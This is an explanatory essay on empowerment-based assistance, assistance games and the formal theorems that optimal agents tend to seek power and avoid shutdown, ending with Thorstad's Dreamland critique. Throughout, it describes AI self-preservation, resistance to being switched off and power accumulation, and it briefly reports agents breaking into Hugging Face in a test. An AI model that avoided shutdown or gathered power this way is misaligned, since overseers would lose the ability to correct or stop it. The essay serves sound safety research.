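# Maximizing human optionality and the formal theorems on power-seeking

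## Options, control and assistance: the background

Human optionality is the range of futures that a person can bring about from their present situation. Some AI researchers propose it as the target for an AI assistant, in place of a guess about what the person wants. For example, a robot that controls the locks on several doors may not know where a person wants to go. It could infer the most likely destination from the person's behavior and open the door that leads there, or it could open whichever doors give the person the most places to go and leave the choice to them. Other researchers have proved that, for most goals one could give an AI system, the best course of action keeps the system's own options open, which in a defined sense means gaining power.

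*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", gives an example with four doors, A to D, in which a person wants to reach the place behind C. A robot that infers goals settles on B by mistake. A robot that looks at the person's options opens B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small for the person, and D because D leads to the same place as C, so opening either would add no new destination. The example favors the second robot because the first one's inference happens to be wrong and an extra open door does no harm. Du and colleagues found that goal inference worked better when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

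### A house with six states

Both designs and the theorems use the Markov decision process, a model of a world where an agent acts step by step. For example, a person stands in the hall of a house. The hall has doors to the kitchen, study, workshop and porch. On the porch, the person can either wait or go through a gate to the garden. The kitchen, study, workshop and garden lock behind anyone who enters, so the person stays there for good.

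Each of these six places is a *state*, a complete situation of the modelled world, as the modeller chose to describe it. Here the modeller recorded only the person's location, so a light left on in the hall doesn't change the state. The *actions* are going through a door and, where allowed, waiting. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state after each action. Every door in this house always leads where it should, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "from the hall take the porch door, from the porch take the gate". A *resting state* is one where the agent can stay for ever, like the kitchen or the porch.

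The model represents a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state. Suppose the kitchen is worth 1 per step, the garden 1.5 and everything else 0. Each reward is multiplied by the *discount rate*, γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². Going to the kitchen yields γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which sums to γ/(1 − γ). The garden takes one step longer to reach and yields 1.5γ²/(1 − γ), so it is the better choice when γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0.5 the kitchen is worth 1 and the garden 0.75; at γ = 0.9 they are worth 9 and 12.15. The person's tastes are the same in both cases, but the second has a longer *horizon*, meaning how far into the future rewards carry significant weight. A modeller can set the horizon through the discount rate or by fixing a number of steps.

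### Inferring the goal

An assistant that infers goals may know everything about the house it works in and still not know the reward function of the person it helps. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers that function from the person's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or close to it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two flaws in using this technique for assistance. The first is that a robot that adopted the inferred function as its own would want coffee for itself because its owner wants coffee in the morning. Giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward easily fixes this. The second flaw, the assumption about behaviour, is harder to fix, because a person who knows that a robot is learning from them has reason to teach it, and good teaching is often an inefficient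 way to do the task.

Their answer was what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, and in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each human action. Suppose θ is the door the person wants, either B or C, with both equally likely at first. The robot assumes that people step toward the door they want with probability 0.8 and toward the other with probability 0.2. One step toward C raises the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94. If the person actually wants a place that isn't on the robot's list, its updates still concentrate probability on B or C.

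An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how a human can benefit from teaching a robot. A paperclip has value θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human acts once and makes two items, either two of one kind or one of each. The robot then acts once, alone, and makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating every θ as equally likely. If the human acts as if no robot existed, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that reads this as expert behaviour learns only that θ is above one half. It takes the middle of that range, 0.75, as its estimate and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot reads this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the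 robot's are worth 3.2 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert demonstration is in general not part of the best joint plan. They also proved that there is always a best joint plan that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can forget the rest of the history.

For years, the framework included few results on how the two parties could learn such a plan efficiently. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated play. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is at least about 63% (exactly, 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computational complexity is false. The human's preference may change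 from round to round, but the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance. If preferences can react to earlier rounds, as they arguably do when an assistant is good at its job, there are provable limits on what the pair can learn.

That result partly answers an objection from the other camp. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue that assistance games assume a true utility function exists and the robot can identify it, while human goals change and may not be identifiable from behaviour. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues answer the objection about change, within the limits above. The objection about identification mostly stands, because their assistant sees the actual reward after every round, whereas a robot at a door cannot directly observe how satisfied the person is.

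### Two measures of optionality

A robot meant to serve a person's options needs a quantity to maximize. The simplest candidate is the number of states the person can reach by the horizon. From the hall, the person can reach 4 states with a horizon of one step. With a horizon of two steps, the person can reach 5: the kitchen, the study, the workshop, the porch (by waiting there) and the garden.

The other candidate is *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into later states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrowed the idea from the theory of communication. Treat the world as a noisy telephone line. The agent's actions over n steps are the message sent, and what the agent senses n steps later is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

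E(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here s is the present state, A is the action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the later state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over outcomes with probabilities p. The difference I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions.

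If the person in the hall picks each of the four doors with probability ¼, the next state has entropy 4 × ¼ × log₂4 = 2 bits. The door determines the room, so H(S′ | A) is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. No other distribution gives more, because the entropy of four reachable states cannot exceed log₂4 = 2 bits. The person's one-step empowerment is therefore 2 bits.

A person might habitually take the kitchen door half the time, the study door a quarter of the time and each of the other two doors an eighth of the time. The *effective empowerment* of these habits is 1.75 bits. The person's empowerment is still 2 bits, because it measures what they could do. Similarly, an agent that maximizes its own empowerment moves to states where empowerment is high, rather than following the mix of actions in the formula. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani,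 2017) gives the example of an agent beside a cliff, which may prefer a spot from which it could jump, yet never jump.

When outcomes are certain, the two measures carry the same information: k reachable states give log₂k bits. They can differ when outcomes are random. If someone rewires the hall so that each door opens on one of the four rooms at random, all four rooms are still reachable and the count is still 4, but empowerment is 0 because the choice of door no longer affects where the person ends up. If instead the kitchen and study doors work, while the other two each lead to the workshop or the porch with equal probability, the count is again 4. Empowerment is log₂3, about 1.58 bits, because the two random doors have the same effect and the person has only three distinct choices. Empowerment seems clearly the better measure of control when outcomes are uncertain.

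Both measures depend on what counts as a different outcome. Counting actions is not enough, as the example of doors C and D showed. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two are the same to someone who only sees which page is showing, but not to someone who also feels their hands move. They therefore treat outcomes as different only if the agent's own sensors can distinguish them. When a robot computes a human's empowerment, though, somebody has to model the human's sensors, and Salge and Polani warn that the choice of model greatly affects which human capacities the robot will protect. If the modelled sensors detect only position, for instance, the measure captures only mobility.

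They describe the time horizon as the formalism's central free parameter. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit. It would need a much longer horizon to accept a restriction now for more freedom later, which is how they describe environmental law.

### From an agent's own options to another's

Klyubin and colleagues devised empowerment as a utility function that would suit any organism without hand-tuning, not as a way to help people. They noticed that agents in very different situations enlarge their own options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, strategy improved when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

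Salge and Polani applied the measure to another agent, with a robot that chooses its actions to raise a human's empowerment. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars the human's way. The robot can block the beam unharmed, and the human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the human pass. It is low when the robot stands right beside the human and gets in the way. The designers gave the robot no specific rules about lasers or politeness, but they did have to supply a model of the human's movements and senses. Du and colleagues later tested the idea with real users.

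In the same paper, Salge and Polani also computed the robot's own empowerment, in a setting where a safety mechanism shuts the robot down whenever the human comes close. The robot's empowerment falls to zero near the human. It starts to fall in the same area where the human's influence over the robot rises, because when one party fully controls a shared variable, the other has no control over it. A robot that maximized its own empowerment would therefore keep its distance from the person who can switch it off.

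### Instrumental convergence

A robot may avoid being switched off even when its objective doesn't mention options or control. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very badly under its objective. It also has reason to gather space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess.

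The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" for these aims because most people file a tax return without feeling any drive to do so. He also notes that the case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent without an easy way to acquire resources may find them not worth the effort, and strong rivals complicate the argument in ways he does not claim to understand.

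These arguments are informal, and nobody can check a claim about "a wide range of final goals" without some way of counting goals. Sceptics have replied that the worry projects human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalises the question using Markov decision processes. It counts goals as reward functions and measures power with a quantity called POWER, which is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state.

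An assistant whose goal is to enlarge a person's options still has a goal, so the thesis may apply to it as well. This raises three questions. The first is whether a person with more options has more power. The hall offers 2 bits whether or not any of its four rooms holds what the person needs. The second is whether an assistant with this goal comes under pressure to gain power itself, since a robot that holds more keys can open more doors. The third is how the time horizon and the description of states change both answers. A calculation that looks only one step ahead leaves out the garden. If the modeller also recorded whether the person switched off the hall light on the way out, the same four doors would lead to eight outcomes, or 3 bits, even though the person could reach no new places.

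## A two-room environment: why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a world of eight states, small enough to work through by hand. From the start state, the agent can move to a shutdown state, the entrance of a left room or the entrance of a right room. It can never leave the shutdown state, and it can't come back from either room. Past the entrance, each room has a lower and an upper state, and the agent can move between them. It can stay in the lower state of either room for ever. The rooms differ only in that the agent can also stay in the upper state of the right room, while in the left room it has to return from the upper state to the lower one on the next step.

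The environment does not specify a reward function. Turner and colleagues vary the reward function and ask how often the best policy goes left, goes right or accepts shutdown.

### What counts as an option

They describe an option by its *visit distribution*, which lists the discounted number of steps that a policy spends in each state. For a state x it is

f(x) = P(s₀ = x) + γ·P(s₁ = x) + γ²·P(s₂ = x) + …

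where sₜ is the agent's state after t steps. Take γ = 0.5. An agent in shutdown has only one visit distribution, with 2 steps in shutdown, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An agent in the lower left state has two. It can stay, which gives 2 steps there, or alternate, which gives 1.33 steps in the lower state and 0.67 in the upper. An agent in the lower right state has the counterparts of both, and also a third: it can move up and stay there, which gives 1 step in each state.

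A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its visits to each state times that state's reward. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value under every reward function, and they count as one option. Turner and colleagues call an option dominated if it is never the only best choice, and the proofs can ignore such options. Alternating in the right room is dominated, since the agent does at least as well by settling in the better of the two states. In the left room, alternating is not dominated, because it is the only way to keep collecting the upper state's reward.

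### POWER

Philosophers disagree about what power is. Turner and colleagues adopt the view that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Write V*(s) for the optimal value, the discounted reward that an agent collects from state s under its best policy. The average of V*(s) over many reward functions is a first measure of power, but it has two faults. It includes R(s), the reward for the state where the agent already is, over which the agent has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). POWER corrects both:

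POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. The future steps have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns their discounted reward into an average per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. One such number averages 1/2, the larger of two averages 2/3, and the largest of n averages n/(n + 1). An agent in shutdown gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in the lower right state can be in the better of two states from the next step on, so its POWER is 2/3. From the lower left state, the agent can also get the better of two rewards on the next step, but if it goes up, it then has to come back down. Its reward therefore averages 2/3 on odd steps and 1/2 on even steps.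 Weighting the steps by the discount gives the formula in the middle row.

| State | POWER | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lower left | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Lower right | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A longer horizon lowers the POWER of the lower left state, toward 7/12 or about 0.583, because the forced returns weigh more.

Empowerment is 1 bit in both rooms, because from either lower state the agent can be in the lower or the upper state after any number of steps. POWER differs between the rooms because it depends on whether the agent can stay in the state it reaches. Turner and colleagues use other small environments to criticise empowerment. In one of them, empowerment differs between even and odd numbers of steps, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. They concede that measuring influence over whole trajectories, rather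 than over a single later state, might fix this.

The same formula applies to a person in the six-state house. If the person's tastes are uniform and independent, the hall's POWER is 4/5 when γ is near 0 and only the next room counts, and 5/6 when γ is near 1 and the garden counts in full. The garden, as a fifth place, adds only 0.03, so on this measure the benefit of extra options shrinks quickly.

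POWER also assumes that the agent finds its best policy, which is a strong assumption about people. Someone choosing a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, but we wouldn't say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, based on the policies the agent would actually choose. Their example has five end states, two of which can be reached only through two specific actions among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent has learned to reach the three easy end states, and to the full 5/6 only when it also knows the two rare actions. Under this definition, an assistant that opens a door the person will never find does not increase their power.

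One action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Which action seeks more can depend on the horizon. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019), an informal companion to the paper, gives the example of two roommates who make a deal in which one chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will both live next year. The first roommate gains POWER when γ is near 0, and the second gains it when γ is near 1.

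### Swapping rewards between states

Uniform rewards are only one possible assumption, and a different one can change which state has the most POWER. If the only reward function considered gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, shutdown has the highest POWER. To avoid depending on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements. A function's *orbit* is the set of all functions produced by reassigning its rewards among the states. With eight states, a function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to the rest has an orbit of eight functions, while a function with eight different rewards has an orbit of 40,320.

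In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as the reverse is. Members for which the two sides tie don't count. "Most" may therefore mean exactly half, but each theorem also gives a condition that guarantees a strict majority in at least one orbit. Critics have objected to counting every member of an orbit equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

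For an example of such a vote, take the small orbit of 28 reward functions that give 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the other six, one function for each pair of states. When the reward function is known, POWER is the best average reward per future step. At every γ above 0, the lower right state has more POWER than the lower left one for 11 of the functions, less for 9 and the same for 8.

The proof that the right can't lose uses a swap that exchanges the two lower states with each other and the two upper states with each other. It runs as follows:

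1. The swap turns "stay in the lower left state" into "stay in the lower right state", and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. The lower right state therefore has a copy of each option of the lower left state, plus one of its own.
2. Take any reward function R under which the lower left state is better, and let R′ be the same function after the swap. Under R′ an agent in the lower right state can earn at least as much as it could from the lower left under R, because the copied options now carry the same rewards.
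3. Under R′ an agent in the lower left state has two options, worth exactly what two of the three options on the right were worth under R. It can earn no more than it could from the lower right under R.
4. Since the left was better under R, the right is better under R′.
5. Swapping again restores R, so no two reward functions share a partner. Every function that favours the left has its own partner in the same orbit that favours the right.

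Some reward functions that favour the lower right state have no counterpart that favours the alternative. For example, the swap leaves the function that gives 1 to both upper states unchanged. Under this function, the lower right state is better because the agent can go up from there and stay.

### The theorems and their conditions

The general results replace the two rooms with any sets of options. One set contains a *copy* of another if swapping states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger. Each conclusion below holds for most reward functions, in the sense just given.

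| Result | Condition | Conclusion | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The options at state s contain a copy of the undominated options at state s′ | s has at least as much POWER as s′ | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9, first part | The options after action a contain a copy of those after action a′, and the agent cannot return to its present state after a′ | a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
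| Proposition 6.9, second part | The same copy exists, and the agent can enter the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these two actions or an equivalent one | a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Theorem 6.13 | One set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and the two share no states with the remaining undominated patterns | Optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set | γ = 1 only |
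| Corollary 6.14 | The agent can reach a given resting state and at least one other | Optimal policies are at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in the given one | γ = 1 only |

The choice between right and left meets both parts of Proposition 6.9, because the agent can't return to the start and each room has only one way in. Going right therefore tends to be optimal and to seek POWER, however short-sighted the agent is, though at γ = 0 as many goals favour left as right. In the house, the porch door has the same advantage over the kitchen door, because a person can stay in either place but can go on to the garden only from the porch.

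Turner and colleagues acknowledge that larger environments seldom have such exact copies. The results for γ = 1 have weaker requirements. In that case the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so only its long-run pattern matters, such as staying in one state or alternating between two, and not the route it takes to get there. By Proposition 6.12, a state with a larger set of these patterns tends to have more POWER at γ = 1.

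Corollary 6.14 bears on switching an agent off. From the start state, the agent can reach four resting states: shutdown, the lower left state and both states of the right room. For most reward functions, the best policy ends up somewhere other than shutdown, and since nothing leads out of shutdown, the agent has to avoid it altogether. The conclusion is weaker for an ordinary resting state, such as a robot idling in the middle of a room. The robot tends not to idle there forever, but it may well pass through or pause. In Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts kill the player, one move can lead to the "game over" state while the others leave thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

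No real agent has γ exactly equal to 1. But POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result about which actions are optimal for later work.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

The best policy for most goals does not always move toward higher POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can go north from its first state, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or northeast, to one with a POWER of 2/3 (for uniform rewards at γ = 1). Going northeast is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, and going north for only one third.

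A simple environment produces these numbers. The northeast action leads to a fork with a resting state on each side. The north action leads to a third resting state, from which the agent can still walk on to the fork. Going north keeps all three resting states available, and the best of three rewards averages 3/4. Going northeast keeps two, and the best of two averages 2/3. Each resting state is best for a third of goals. The agent goes north if the northern one is best. Otherwise it goes northeast, because the northern route would make it spend a step in an inferior state.

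The two measures differ because POWER is a mean, whereas the share of goals for which an action is optimal behaves more like a median. A minority of goals gain a lot from the northern state. The majority lose a single step by going there, which hardly affects an average over a long future but is enough to make going there suboptimal for each of them. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a more extreme example, in which a skewed reward distribution makes a dead end optimal with probability about 91%.

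Theorem 6.13 is similarly limited, since it covers where optimal policies end up, not which action they take first. The two questions coincide when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to more patterns then tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues think this situation is fairly common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

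### Agents that do not act optimally

The theorems so far concern perfect decision-makers, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the swap argument doesn't require them. A decision procedure takes some parameter, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. It is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if some rearrangement of the parameter always turns a preference for A into a preference for B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. Counting ties, the procedure is at least as likely to choose B as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in each orbit.

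In a simplified Pac-Man, the player dies, gets an apple or gets a cherry. These outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. An agent that maximizes utility survives in four orders, because death has the highest utility in the other two. An agent that minimizes utility also survives in four, because death has the lowest utility in two. An agent that chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility survives with probability above 0.99 in the same four orders as the maximizer. The tendency to survive is weaker for a "satisficer", which picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3. It always survives in two orders and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever its utilities are is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

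Counting several swaps also gives a stronger result for the eight-state environment. Shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of any of three other resting states, so at γ = 1 avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. The earlier paper guaranteed only half. With independent uniform rewards, the share is about 76%. The excess over three quarters comes from alternating in the left room, which is another way to do better than shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die at once.

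The same counting argument can also imply that an agent will probably die, depending on what the agent chooses between. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, another video game, the agent stands on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If it picks its first action by rewards attached to the actions themselves, at least four times as many reward functions favour the other four actions as favour the ladder, so it usually dies. It usually climbs down if it chooses by where it will end up instead. The tendency to stay alive therefore applies to agents that choose among distant outcomes, and these agents are also more useful.

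Turner and Tadepalli then consider learning algorithms in the same game, with rewards for the items that the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, while swords, torches and amulets are in other rooms. Swapping the key's reward with that of any other item can make a reward-maximizing agent leave the room, so at least three times as many positive weightings of the items lead it to leave as to stay. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never reaches the key, and no change of rewards can make it leave the room. It is therefore not retargetable in this way, though algorithms that explore better are.

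From this they speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and will produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power. They think the only reason agents in 2022 posed no such danger was that those agents could not learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. In July 2026, according to the evaluator METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident neither proves nor refutes a theorem about optimal policies.

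### Agents shaped by training

Designers do not pick reward functions at random, and training is supposed to remove the bad goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines whether the result still holds after training. It considers the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

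The agent's behaviour in training does not constrain the rewards of states it has never visited. Krakovna and Kramar place the trained agent in such a state, where one action is certain to shut it down and the others lead to more unvisited states. Swapping rewards among these unvisited states does not change what was optimal in training, so the resulting reward function is still in the compatible set, and the swap argument applies within that set.

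In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If γ is high enough, the discounted number of visits to such a recurrent state is more than 1. If shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal, its reward must therefore be higher than the recurrent state's. Swapping the two rewards means shutdown is no longer optimal, because the recurrent state now has the higher reward and the agent can collect it more than once. With n such recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

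The horizon determines n. A state that the agent reaches on the third step and never leaves counts toward n once γ exceeds about 0.62. If the agent reaches it on the tenth step instead, γ has to exceed about 0.82. A more far-sighted agent therefore has more states to exchange with shutdown, and the guaranteed share rises.

This result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list as topics for later work. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from the compatible set. No training state can be reachable from the new state. Rewards cannot be negative, which matters a good deal when shutdown is rewarded only once, because an agent that received the same negative reward in every state would choose shutdown to avoid receiving more. The random choice of goal seems the most doubtful assumption, since a learning algorithm may well favour some compatible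 goals over others.

### From the theorems to other agents

None of these theorems includes a second agent with its own goals. Any people in the environment are modelled only as part of its transitions. In the eight-state world, for example, an agent that goes right gains POWER without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. This is an extrapolation, and they write in the same paper that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

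Proving the conjecture would require a model in which one agent can take something from another. In a review posted under *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth pointed out that a plain Markov decision process is badly suited to this. Each state is a single undivided object, so it is hard to describe resources or which parts of the world each agent controls. Agents with distant goals would all compete for the few quantities through which nearby actions can influence distant events, so Wentworth suggested looking for those quantities, and Turner agreed.

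Turner has changed his view of what follows. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023 he added a note to the 2019 post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. As Turner and Tadepalli explain, reward changes a network during training but does not ensure the trained network pursues reward. The mathematics still holds, but a theorem about the best policy for a reward function is less informative about a trained agent if the agent isn't trying to maximize that function.

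*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But in many situations no option gives clearly more power than another, and then the claim doesn't help predict what an agent will do. It is more useful when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

An assistant that enlarges a person's options has one particular reward function, which its designers chose with care. The three-quarters bound means that most rearrangements of that function favour avoiding shutdown, but the function itself could be one of the exceptions. To find out, the designers would have to work out the best policy for that reward function in the environment where the assistant will act.

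## Splitting the shutdown state: how the description of states changes the result

The theorems count reward functions by moving rewards from state to state. A part of the environment with more states therefore has more chances of holding the highest reward, even if nobody cares how those states differ. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses this to reverse the result about shutdown in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

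### Dreamland

Thorstad keeps the eight-state environment with its two rooms but replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and for everyone outside, the agent is effectively switched off.

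Three such states are enough to reverse the result, provided the agent can also stay in any of them. Swapping the entrance of the right room with one Dreamland state, and the room's lower and upper states with the other two, turns every option in the right room into an option in Dreamland. Dreamland also has an option that the room lacks, which is staying at its entrance. The same swap works for the left room. By the second part of Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room, for most reward functions and at every discount rate.

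A simpler environment shows the size of the effect. Suppose the agent can settle in one of two states outside or n states inside, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. When γ is near 1, the route hardly matters, so the agent heads for the state with the highest reward, and each of the n + 2 states is equally likely to have it.

| States inside | Share of goals for which going in is optimal | POWER inside (uniform rewards) |
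|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/11 | 9/10 |
| 98 | 98/100 | 98/99 |

The first row shows ordinary shutdown, which an agent would avoid under two thirds of goals. When shutdown is split into nine states, the agent would choose to shut down under more than four fifths of goals, although nothing outside shutdown has changed.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. In that case the threat isn't "durable", his word for having no easy fix, because engineers could build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply. But if nine states can count for no more than one, we can infer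 little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

Dreamland looks weak as a practical fix. It could be made large enough, since every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a computer can be in. But the world outside contains computers too, so an agent that stays out can reach just as many states of this kind, and others besides. A real Dreamland would also run on a machine that somebody could unplug, which Thorstad's model assumes can't happen. Without that assumption, an agent with a favourite state in Dreamland has a reason to secure the machine's power supply before it goes in, which is the sort of behaviour Dreamland was meant to prevent.

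The result also depends on the agent having to choose once and for all. If it could wait outside and enter whenever it liked, with nine states inside and two outside, its POWER when γ is near 1 would be 11/12 while it waited and 9/10 once it had gone in. Entering at once would still be best for 9/11 of goals, because waiting only delays the reward. A larger Dreamland would make more goals favour entering, but it would never give the agent more POWER inside than it has while waiting outside.

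A more basic problem is that these shares describe goals drawn at random. An agent that only wants to play chess gives every Dreamland state the same low reward, so adding more states won't make it enter Dreamland. Thorstad can accept this objection, because it applies equally to the original theorem. Anyone who doubts that we can use random goals to predict whether agents would enter Dreamland should have the same doubt about shutdown.

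The other reply, that agents would value similar states alike, is less of a problem for the theorems than Thorstad suggests. If all nine Dreamland states always share one reward, they behave as a single state, and the figures return to 1/3 and 1/2. If they form three groups of three, the figures are 3/5 and 3/4. One can merge the states that no relevant goal distinguishes and apply the theorems to the smaller environment. But somebody has to decide which states to merge before counting, and that decision largely determines the result. A defender could argue that people build AI systems to affect the world, so the systems' goals will distinguish many outcomes there but very few ways of being switched off. That seems right, but it is a claim about what designers want, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed not to depend on such a claim.

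### What fixes the number of states

If a modeller could split states at will, the theorems would have no fixed implications. The forum user ofer raised this objection with Turner, giving the example of a student who describes everything she does on a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's content, different courses of action never lead to the same state. The environment becomes a regularly branching tree, and with independent rewards every state has the same POWER.

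Turner once accepted this objection but rejects it in *MDPs are not subjective*. Engineers give an agent a definite set of inputs, such as camera images or game screens, and outputs, such as numbers sent to its motors. If the next input depends only on the present input and the latest action, these choices and the behaviour of the world together determine the whole model. Someone who says that the "game over" screen in Pac-Man is five googolplex different states is making a false factual claim about the agent's inputs. Turner adds that if the claim were true, most goals would make it optimal to die immediately.

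Turner's reply answers people who split states only in their description, but Thorstad proposes building a different environment, in which the agent's inputs really do vary after it goes in. By Turner's own reasoning, most reward functions would then favour going in. His reply therefore leads to the first side of Thorstad's dilemma, where only the practical objections about unplugged machines and computers outside remain.

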